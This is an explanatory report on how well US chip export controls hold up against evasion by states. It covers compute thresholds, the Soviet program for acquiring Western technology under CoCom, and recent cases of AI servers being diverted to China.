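# How Effective Are Chip Export Controls Against Determined Evasion by States?

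## What do chip export controls restrict, and how would we know if they work?

Chip export controls are government rules that restrict the sale of advanced computer chips, and of the equipment for making them, to foreign states and companies. The most important ones today are American and cover the processors that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their main target is China, though Russia, Iran and North Korea are also cut off from these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. BIS says in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it restricts these chips because AI models trained on them can help China design and use weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

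Restricted chips reach China despite the controls, some through front companies that pose as the real buyer to hide who will receive them. Whether the controls have failed depends on what one measures and on what they could have achieved.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Making and using a model both consist mainly of multiplying numbers and adding up the products. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many thousands of these calculations in parallel. The standard example is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. It has one large computing die next to five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply the die with numbers.

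Training is the computation that produces the weights, and its size is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, one chip would need about 8,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, while a cluster of 32,000 would need three months. Training runs of this size therefore need tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them.

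Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions. A single answer takes a few chips for a few seconds, but a company with millions of users needs thousands of chips at all hours. During inference, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new piece of text, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed.

### How to count compute

US rules sort chips by a score called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 makes a good worked example. The datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut by which the chip skips some of the multiplications by zero, and doubles the nominal speed. The legal formula, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence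 Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), excludes the shortcut. So:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The 16-bit figures give the same score, since the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. A data center chip falls under the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimeter of die. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the higher threshold. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 at almost ten times the limit, which is consistent with the 1,600 threshold.

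Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares chips by their dense 8-bit operations per second, so for many chips the conversion is TPP divided by 15,832. On this scale, an older Nvidia A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100, and a newer B200 counts as more than two.

The H100e unit does not account for memory. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China to stay under earlier US limits, has less than a sixth of the processing power of the H200, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The H200 has the same computing die as the H100, with more and better memory, so an H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100e. Yet the H20 runs inference 20 percent faster than an H100, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Counting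 a stockpile of H20s in H100e therefore understates how useful it is for running a finished model.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The US controls such foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS regulations, a foreign-made chip is subject to US export law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant where some essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories currently cannot operate without American tools, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip. The version for advanced computing applies to shipments anywhere in the world, including those from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian buyer.

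BIS developed the approach against a single company, the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS widened the rule to other Chinese organizations in 2022 and announced a version for Russia less than 24 hours after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine.

A sale can be subject to US export law and still be legal. The usual restriction is a license requirement, which means the seller must get BIS's permission before exporting the item, sending it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a country. BIS announces in advance whether it will presume approval, decide case by case, or presume denial, which for most sellers amounts to a ban.

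License requirements can attach to a destination or to a customer. The Entity List names companies and organizations that nobody may supply with specified goods without BIS's permission. A listed company could avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended them to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended that change from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). AI chips are subject to a further safeguard. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license wherever in the world it takes delivery, as BIS (2026) restated in May guidance.

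Enforcement is the weaker half of the system. BIS investigates and the Justice Department prosecutes crimes, but both need the host government's help abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that when Commerce investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, its agents inspected the sites with Singaporean police. The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal probe. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, puts BIS's total budget at $191 million. It estimates that smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year.

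### The rules since 2022

- October 2022: BIS required licenses for exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the performance thresholds and extended license requirements to dozens of other countries from which chips might travel on to China.
- April 2025: the Commerce Department required a license for the H20, a restriction it lifted in July.
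- December 2025: the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200 to China, and in January 2026 BIS moved such applications from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS tightened the rules again, chiefly to cover remote access, meaning the use over a network of chips that stay in another country.

The US has both tightened and loosened its controls, so whether a shipment is legal can depend on its date. Shipping an H20 to Shenzhen without a license was legal in March 2025 but illegal in May. China also restricts some chips. Epoch AI notes that after the US lifted its H20 restriction, China restricted H20 imports itself.

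### China is not under the same regime as Russia

For AI chips, US law puts China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in the same group of arms-embargoed countries. Unlike the other three, China otherwise faces controls only on particular goods and remains one of America's largest trading partners. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a legal route for exporting AI chips to China and Macau only. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000, about 1.3 times the H100's score, and stay under a memory bandwidth limit, and the seller must meet a list of conditions.

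Russia, Iran and North Korea are under broad sanctions. The foreign direct product rule for Russia, for example, covers foreign-made goods in any category of the US control list, as well as further items on supplementary lists. The advanced computing rule is narrower, covering only specified chips, the computers that contain them and related technology. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) also excludes Russia and Iran from the exceptions that allow some shipments without a license.

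Smugglers can hide goods bound for China in an enormous legal trade, and Chinese buyers can often choose between a legal chip and a better illegal one. A server bound for Iran is harder to hide because there is much less legal trade, but far smaller quantities would make a difference to Iran.

### Four measures of effectiveness

One way to judge the controls is by the smuggled share, the fraction of a state's compute that arrives illegally. Headlines tend to report this figure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. But the share depends on legal supply as well as smuggling. It falls if Washington licenses more H200s and rises if Washington bans H20s, even if the amount smuggled stays the same. The share also differs between training and inference. For 2024, CNAS's median estimates were that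 smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired and 6 percent of the inference capacity.

The price premium is what buyers pay above the normal price to get a restricted chip. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices are 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. Individual deals vary. In one, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million. At double the price, a fixed budget buys half as many chips. But chips are only part of the cost of a data center, and a government that wants them badly enough can pay the premium. The premium can also shrink because demand has moved elsewhere, even if smuggling has become no easier.

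Another measure is delay, the time between when American companies can buy a chip in quantity and when the restricted state can. Delay matters because chips improve quickly. If their speed doubles every year and a half, a buyer three years behind has chips a quarter as fast as the newest ones. BIS used the same reasoning when companies complained that the 2022 rules took effect too abruptly, answering that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up.

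Denied capability is the gap between what the state can do and what it could have done without the controls. It comes closest to the purpose that BIS states, but it is the hardest to measure because analysts have to model a world without controls. The Institute for Progress estimated that under a complete ban in 2026, with no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China. The ratio would drop below four if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip for the Chinese market. Such a comparison has to assume that China's own chip industry develops the same way in both cases, which critics of the controls dispute. A member of Congress passed on to BIS a company's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. To the extent that happens, the controls deny less capability each year.

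An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a state would buy 1,000,000 H100e in a year without restrictions, and smugglers bring in 40,000 regardless of what the law permits.

| | Strict controls | Loose controls |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and own production | 60,000 | 360,000 |
| Smuggled | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Smuggled share | 40% | 10% |
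| Shortfall from 1,000,000 | 90% | 60% |

The same amount of compute is smuggled in both columns. Strict controls look four times worse when measured by smuggled share, even though they leave the state with a quarter as much compute. The size of the real leak also depends on the comparison, since Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100e is a third of China's compute but only about 3 percent of the world's.

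Whether a 90 percent shortfall in chips counts as a success depends on which capability the controls were meant to deny. With 100,000 H100s, the state in the example could still complete the 10^26 FLOP training run described above in about a month. If the controls were meant to prevent that run, they failed. If they were meant to stop the state from doing ten such runs at once, or from serving the resulting model to hundreds of millions of people, they may have worked rather well.

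### Three degrees of state involvement

"China smuggles chips" can describe quite different arrangements. In commercial smuggling, brokers buy chips abroad and sell them to companies for profit, without the involvement of the receiving country's government. The methods are often crude. According to CNAS, Chinese sellers told reporters about foreign shell companies and shipments labeled as tea or toys.

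Tolerated smuggling involves the same brokers and buyers, but the receiving state knows about the trade and allows it. There is good evidence that China at least tolerates smuggling. Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips is not illegal there, and CNAS found 132 listings for them in a partial search of three Chinese online marketplaces. This evidence does not show that the government organizes the trade, and no state is obliged to enforce another's export law.

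In directed acquisition, the state itself decides what to get, pays for it, and assigns its own people to get it, possibly including its intelligence services. A broker gives up when the risk exceeds the profit, but a ministry can run at a loss for years and shield its agents from foreign prosecutors.

Outsiders cannot easily tell directed acquisition from the other two, since a state would sensibly use brokers as cover. Every diversion case known to Epoch AI went through middlemen. Its model includes a share of chips (median 18 percent) that end users import outside the visible gray market, and journalists are least likely to find these schemes. The published estimates therefore mostly describe what for-profit smugglers achieve. They are weak evidence of the most a determined state could obtain, and a state that can already get what it wants from brokers has little reason to reveal that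 maximum.

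## How much did the Soviet Union obtain in spite of CoCom, and did it help?

The Soviet Union is the best-documented case of directed acquisition. Its government ran a permanent program to acquire Western technology, with a budget, priority codes and annual reports. In 1981 a KGB officer gave the West a detailed account of the program. Its main obstacle was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which Western states agreed on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc.

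### A gentlemen's agreement

The United States and its allies founded CoCom in 1949. By the end of the 1980s it had seventeen members, including most NATO countries and Japan. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom remained an informal "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty because some governments preferred not to advertise that they discriminated against trade with the Soviet bloc. Delegates met regularly in Paris and decided by consensus which goods to restrict, including computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and other goods with both civilian and military uses. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994.

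Each member then enforced the lists through its own licensing office and customs service, so an exporter had to deceive only one government. Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the United States was the only member that also controlled re-exports. Once a French or Japanese machine reached a buyer in a neutral country, its home country's law no longer applied to it. Many states outside CoCom did not enforce such restrictions either. Even inside CoCom, customs officers hesitated to open sealed goods in transit without strong evidence of a crime.

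### From the design bureau to the KGB

The fullest public description of the Soviet program is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper by US intelligence. An order went through five steps:

1. Weapons designers in twelve industries wrote requests for particular documents or machines. Some named the Western company that had them, or even the person.
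2. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), which brought together the heads of the defense ministries, approved the requests and ranked them. It had a fund of about half a billion rubles a year to pay for them.
3. The VPK assigned each request to one or more collectors. These included the KGB, the GRU (military intelligence), the Ministry of Foreign Trade, scientific bodies and the intelligence services of Eastern Europe.
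4. The State Committee for Science and Technology processed what came in and monitored how industry used it.
5. The ministries calculated what they had saved, and the VPK reported the totals to the Communist Party leadership.

In the late 1970s, three ministries jointly asked for samples of the memory for a cruise missile's computer, along with documents on it. The VPK gave the request its "most critical" code, allocated up to 170,000 rubles and told the KGB to get them.

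The KGB's science and technology directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU had some 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected technology as part of their duties. Together with their East European partners, the two services met 60 to 70 percent of the requests that were fulfilled, and about 90 percent of those Moscow considered most significant. The Ministry of Foreign Trade met about 15 percent, mostly by open means.

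The VPK mainly wanted single items to copy or learn from. A separate trade diversion program bought production equipment in bulk. In one year in the early 1970s, the program illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces for treating silicon wafers and 10 machines for aligning the patterns of a chip's layers. Private Western traders did much of this work. They signed contracts in Moscow, set up front companies, arranged shipping and received payment by letter of credit, so Soviet officials ran little risk. US intelligence had identified more than 300 participating firms in over 30 countries.

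### What the program brought in

Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 VPK requests. They brought in over 30,000 pieces of hardware and over 400,000 documents, and Soviet industry used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents to improve its equipment. By the early 1980s the VPK was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year, and the collectors were meeting about a third of them.

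A panel that reviewed American export controls in 1987 reported a higher success rate. According to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, the 3,500 requests were half of the total. The two rates may be compatible, because unmet requests stayed open. If collectors meet a third of the open requests each year, then after two years they have met

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or 56 percent

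of any given batch. On either count a large share of the orders went unfilled for at least a year, although the VPK could offer money and two intelligence services. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took this as a strong sign that export controls, counterintelligence and company security had some effect.

The ministries credited the program with saving at least 1.4 billion rubles in research costs over the five years. The aviation ministry and the ministry responsible for tanks and optics accounted for almost half a billion rubles of that. The white paper equates that smaller sum with $800 million and more than 100,000 person-years of research. The CIA's first public paper on the subject, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted in *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), had been vaguer, citing hundreds of millions of dollars in saved research costs and chipmaking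 equipment worth hundreds of millions more.

The dollar figures are unreliable. The white paper converts the VPK's fund of half a billion rubles into $1.4 billion, but converts savings of almost the same number of rubles into $800 million. At the rate that the 1987 panel cites for 1980, $1.47 to the ruble, half a billion rubles would be $735 million. A press report of the time, *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*, presented the $1.4 billion as annual savings, but it was the size of the purchasing fund. The article also quotes a congressional source who warned that the real value might be much lower.

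It is not clear that the program saved more rubles than it cost. Half a billion a year comes to 2.5 billion over five years, against 1.4 billion in recorded savings. This comparison is rough, because the VPK probably spent less than the full fund, since so many requests went unmet, and the savings covered only some of the acquisitions. They also left out the value of weapons that Soviet industry could not have built alone. Even so, the recorded savings are far below an estimate that members of Congress heard. *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1984) repeated that estimate, which held that Western technology had saved Moscow well over $100 billion in military research. The ministries reported savings of about $640 million for 1980, and at that rate it would take more than 150 years to save $100 billion.

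### Where the figures came from

Much of this detail comes from a single leak by a KGB officer, code-named "Farewell," who described the program to the West in 1981. The National Academies panel called the Farewell papers remarkable but warned that their authors may have inflated their own successes to impress superiors. The ministries also calculated their own savings. US intelligence conceded that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate, but judged the savings estimates conservative because they left out capital costs.

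The American side also wanted to spread a message. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, mailed the white paper to outside commentators on the day of its release and told them that thousands of copies would go to defense contractors and foreign governments. The paper does not name the agency that wrote it, but Gates remarked in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) that the recipient might find its "graphics and style familiar".

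The totals also count a request for one manual the same as a request for a very expensive machine. The Soviets themselves rated only 5 to 10 percent of the fulfilled requests as most significant. About 90 percent of the documents were unclassified, and only 10 to 20 percent of those were under any proprietary, export or other control. Together with the classified tenth, this means that 19 to 28 percent of the documents were restricted in some way. The 1987 panel wrote that about 70 percent of the items acquired in the West were subject to export controls, but in the white paper that percentage describes only the most significant acquisitions and includes classified material.

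Some of the worst losses came from espionage and had little to do with export controls. Soviet engineers estimated that using documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them five years and 35 million rubles. The 1987 panel concluded that such espionage was the most valuable channel and that export controls could not stop it.

### Copied computers and smuggled chip machinery

In 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies began to develop Ryad, a family of large general-purpose computers. Their engineers modeled it on IBM's 360 series and later on the 370, the dominant American mainframes of the period. They most needed information, and in the mid-1970s the VPK had the KGB look for technical documents on three models of the 370 and its operating system. According to the CIA paper that the Congressional Research Service reprinted, using a proven design removed many of the risks of developing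 a new computer and saved considerable time and labor. It also meant starting late, since IBM had announced the 360 in 1964. Ryad eventually made up virtually all of the bloc's work on large general-purpose computers.

The Soviet Union used smugglers to obtain Western chipmaking equipment. The best-known network belonged to Werner Bruchhausen, a West German trader who, according to the CIA, ran as many as fifty front companies in six countries, including the United States. Galeev and Sastry date his semiconductor smuggling to 1977–1980 and write that it directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design. The contribution of his smuggling is hard to isolate because the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, some of them legally.

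Together, these machines mattered a great deal. William Casey, the director of the CIA, said that Western technology had equipped Zelenograd, the Soviet counterpart of Silicon Valley, from scratch. In 1982 the CIA estimated that the acquired equipment and know-how, if combined, could meet all of the Soviet military's needs for high-quality chips, or half of the country's total needs. This was an estimate of potential output, and the number of working chips the plants produced would depend on their engineers, materials and maintenance.

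### The VAX diversion

In late 1983 another West German trader, Richard Mueller, tried to deliver seven large VAX computers to the Soviet Union. The VAX, made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation, was valuable for designing chips. Mueller's front companies bought the machines in the United States and sent them through South Africa, West Germany and Sweden. West German and Swedish customs officers seized part of the shipment shortly before it was due to leave for the Soviet Union.

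Officials gave different impressions of what got through. Stephen Bryen, who ran trade security at the Pentagon, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the authorities had recovered seven of fifteen containers and that the bulk had reached the Soviets. The following year's white paper instead stresses that Sweden and West Germany seized much of the equipment. Bryen also claimed that Moscow had gained five years in computing, data communications, software and chip technology. That is a large gain to attribute to eight containers from an incomplete delivery, and Bryen's job was to argue for tighter controls.

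The seized shipment was also only one of many. Between 1978 and 1983 Mueller delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars, and at one time he had more than 75 firms. Smuggling can therefore mostly succeed even when authorities make a spectacular seizure.

### Did Toshiba's milling machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

The most famous breach of CoCom needed no front companies. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, sold the Soviet Union several computer-controlled milling machines that could cut complex shapes along nine axes. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controls and software. The sale was worth $17 million. According to Galeev and Sastry, Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, and Norway's trade ministry listed the controls as spare parts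 for a civilian plant.

After the sale became public in 1987, American officials blamed it for a new generation of quiet Soviet submarines, which NATO found harder to track. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the report of a second panel on export controls, supports the charge. It states that the Soviets used the machines to mass-produce low-noise propellers, which substantially reduced America's ability to detect Soviet submarines and surface ships. The mechanism is plausible because a more precisely shaped blade can disturb the water less and so make less noise.

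The timing fits less well. According to the same panel, the Soviets acquired the machines in late 1983 and early 1984. They then had to install the machines, cut propellers and fit them to submarines. But by June 1985 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, was already saying that Soviet submarines had been closing a gap that was significant ten years earlier (*The contest for undersea supremacy*, The Christian Science Monitor). Most of that progress must have come before the Toshiba machines could have had any effect.

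A rival explanation for the quieter Soviet submarines is the spy ring of John Walker, an American who passed US Navy secrets to Moscow for nearly two decades until his arrest in 1985. Rule (2013), in *The BELUGA Class Soviet SS and the Walker Spy Ring Impact*, argues that Walker's material showed Soviet commanders how easily the Americans could hear their submarines. He links it to a new doctrine that put quietness above speed and led the Soviet Navy to cancel an experimental submarine. National Security Journal's *Russia's Victor III-Class Submarine Has a Message for the U.S. Navy* also attributes the quietness of the Victor III, which surprised the US Navy in the late 1970s, to the Walker ring. Neither source establishes how much Walker contributed, but if the Victor III was already quiet by then, the Toshiba machines cannot be the reason.

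The machines may well have made later propellers better or easier to produce in quantity, but they did not start the move toward quieter submarines, which also makes the cost to the West uncertain. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, traces the often-repeated figure of $30 billion in damage mainly to a claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

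### How far behind did the Soviet Union remain?

The embargo failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military rival. Lind and Mastanduno find the record less clear on a more modest aim, keeping the West ahead in advanced military technology. The West kept a lead, but estimates of its size varied widely.

| Year | Source | Field | Western lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Maurice Mountain, US Defense Department | Electronics | 2–5 years |
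| 1984 | Richard Perle, US Defense Department | Computers and microelectronics | 3–5 years |
| 1985 | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |
| 1986 | CIA | Semiconductors | 8–9 years |
| 1987 | National Academies | Most dual-use technology | 5–10 years |

Chips improve so quickly that the difference between a four-year lag and an eight-year lag is large. It is also uncertain whether the gap was narrowing. Perle and the white paper both held that smuggling had cut the lead from ten or twelve years, but Perle dated that earlier lead to the mid-1960s and the white paper to the mid-1970s. The 1987 panel saw no sign that the gap was closing. Its successor found the United States ahead in 15 of 20 military technologies in 1990, up from 13 in 1986.

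Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that the American lead was two to five years and that controls on electronics had contributed part of it. Philip Hanson, a British economist who studied Soviet technology imports, judged in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay Soviet progress.

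Merton quotes the CIA economist James Noren, who recalled in 2001 that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about export controls. The United States often failed to get its allies to cooperate, and the Soviets usually found substitutes within their own bloc. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in 1979 that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much. In its 1986 report, the CIA called export controls only "possibly" a factor in the semiconductor lag and blamed Soviet production and management more.

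The controls may have been useful even if the skeptics are right, because a substitute can take longer to obtain, work less well or cost more. Precision ball bearings for missile guidance are an example. The Soviet Union legally bought American grinding machines for them in the 1970s. According to the CIA's 1982 paper, Soviet factories could probably have made good enough bearings on their own machines, but it would have taken a long time and they would have had to discard an abnormally large share of their output. A ban on the American machines would have delayed the bearings without preventing them.

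### Why copying kept the Soviets behind

Most Soviet chips were based on Western ones. The KR580IK80A, for example, was a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor, and its makers worked the American part number into its name. Casey said Soviet engineers had copied imperfections from some of the American samples.

Copying spares the copier the designer's dead ends but leaves it behind, because it has to wait for a product to exist, get hold of one, work out how it functions and learn to manufacture it while the original maker moves on. Suppose that Western firms double the number of transistors on their best chip every two years, and that a Soviet institute needs five years to mass-produce a copy of a chip after its release. When the copy is ready, the newest Western chip has 2^(5/2), or nearly six, times as many transistors. If the institute then starts copying that chip, it will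 be equally far behind five years later.

More complex chips also take longer to copy. US intelligence expected that Soviet engineers would soon have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fit together and master harder manufacturing steps. If the five years in the example become seven, the Western advantage grows from almost six times to more than eleven. The white paper predicted that reliance on copying would widen the Soviet lag in microelectronics. The historian Chris Miller, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, later wrote that the strategy "condemned them to backwardness".

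Obtaining a chip solves only part of the problem. The National Academies panel noted that American companies needed considerable time to duplicate a product in their own foreign plants, even with every process detail and all the equipment. It concluded that losing a few units of most products would have little military significance. The exception was what specialists called keystone equipment, machines that make large quantities of other goods. A precision grinder can keep making bearings for missiles, while a smuggled computer may be obsolete in a few years. This is one reason US officials shifted their attention from finished products to manufacturing equipment and know-how from the late 1970s.

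### An embargo against a failing economy

The Soviet Union also made poor use of technology that it had bought openly. Merton gives the example of 4,000 photocopiers that Xerox sold to the country, many of which stood idle years later. A 1975 survey found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. The economist Morris Bornstein concluded in 1985 that Western technology had raised productivity only modestly because Soviet industry struggled to absorb it.

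Factory managers had good reason to resist new equipment, because installing it could interrupt production and they answered for meeting the current year's quota. Secrecy isolated research institutes from one another and from the designers who needed their results. Soviet organizations also competed for smuggled goods. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another. The military suffered less from these problems because it had first claim on people, money and equipment. This priority helps explain why many Soviet weapons in the field were as modern as Western ones even though the technology behind them lagged.

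All this makes the effect of the embargo very hard to measure. Either an effective embargo or an inefficient economy could leave a country behind in computers and chips, and there is no otherwise identical Soviet Union that traded freely with the West to compare against. The photocopiers show that open trade would not have closed the gap by itself, but the embargo may still have contributed to it, since the unmet VPK requests were for things that Soviet weapons designers wanted.

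The embargo and the inefficiency of Soviet industry also reinforced each other. Smuggled machines came without the manufacturer's engineers, spare parts or training, which inefficient factories needed most. Soviet industry was slow to develop its own replacements, so the items that the embargo did stop were harder to do without. A country with stronger industry would have depended less on smuggled machines and got more out of those it obtained.

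## How do restricted chips reach China through third countries?

Private traders buy AI chips through front companies and send them to China through countries where the sale looks ordinary. Chipmaking machines once reached the Soviet Union in much the same way. Most of the detailed evidence on chip smuggling comes from criminal cases, many of which have yet to go to trial.

### From Nvidia to the last buyer

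Nvidia relies on other companies, such as Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Super Micro, to build its chips into servers. According to Fortune (2025), these companies sell the servers to data center operators around the world, directly or through intermediaries. A server that ends up in China may have had four or five owners, each of whom knew little about the chain beyond the next owner.

When a server is bound for a data center in Malaysia, Nvidia knows which server maker bought the chips, and the server maker knows who ordered the server. The server maker's compliance staff can ask who owns the buyer, what it wants the servers for and where it will install them. But if the buyer is a distributor, it may sell to a reseller that neither Nvidia nor the server maker has ever dealt with. From then on, both companies depend on the documents their customers pass back to them. Even a visit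 to the data center shows only where the server was that day, because a server with eight AI chips is small enough to be trucked away again.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but further down the supply chain. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he called knowing the end users "a real problem" because they were not his customers. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes him blaming the smuggling on leakage from a "customer's customer's customer." This account suits Nvidia, but it also fits most known cases, in which the servers were diverted after at least one sale that looked legal.

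The written testimony *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) describes a global team at Nvidia that evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and looks for red flags. Nvidia has also asked Dell and Super Micro to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they bought, according to a press report that Fortune cites. A newer tool, Fleet Intelligence, is meant to verify the identity and location of chips beyond Nvidia's immediate customers. Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would accept it.

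### What the law expects a seller to know

Until late 2026, American companies could ship advanced AI chips to a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia or Singapore without a license, provided they did not know that the chips would travel on to China. US export regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness that this is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a seller ignores facts or avoids learning them. According to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the nonprofit C4ADS, exporters also have to trace end users down the supply chain, and BIS has published warning signs for resellers and distributors. To remove doubt, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a license to supply a particular customer.

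The legal risk shrinks with each sale. BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export without proving intent, but prosecutors must prove a willful violation to convict someone of a crime. A server maker that sold to a plausible Malaysian company and kept the paperwork has a good defense if a later owner sends the machines to China. The person who arranges the shipment to China has no such defense, but often lives where American police cannot arrest them.

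Inventing a plausible buyer can be easy. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Tampa prosecution in which the buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a company that prosecutors say had never completed a real estate deal. In a Los Angeles case, shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore left the United States with apparently valid paperwork, and neither destination required a license at the time.

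On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a license requirement for advanced chips bound for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Buyers with an American headquarters are exempt. BIS can therefore examine the buyer before the chips leave, but the review does not establish what the buyer will do with them afterwards.

### The Super Micro case

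The prosecution with the largest alleged sum is against people who worked for or with Super Micro, a California server maker. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the former general manager of its Taiwanese branch, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a Taiwanese broker. Prosecutors allege that the three schemed to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a pass-through company that hid the real customers. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says it is cooperating and that the men's actions violated its policies.

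*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites press reports that identify the recipient of the $2.5 billion order as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. The order was suspiciously large for Thailand's data center capacity. At $34,000 per chip, roughly the average for Megaspeed, another large importer in the region, it would buy about 74,000 chips. Grunewald estimates that these would need more than 100 megawatts of power, while all of Thailand's data centers together have a few hundred.

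Super Micro's compliance team checked the servers in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 of them. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw nonworking dummy servers and that the real ones had already gone to China, some in unmarked boxes. One auditor was allegedly away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

Sun and others allegedly used similar deception against the Commerce Department's own inspection. According to the indictment, a recording from December 18, 2025, the day before the visit, captured them swapping serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Counting boxes and reading labels can't confirm that the chips are there, so an inspector has to see the servers run.

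Sun has since pleaded guilty. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement, dated November 12, 2026, covers four counts and requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) instead dates the plea to October. Sun is in home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large.

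### Cases in Taiwan, Texas and Singapore

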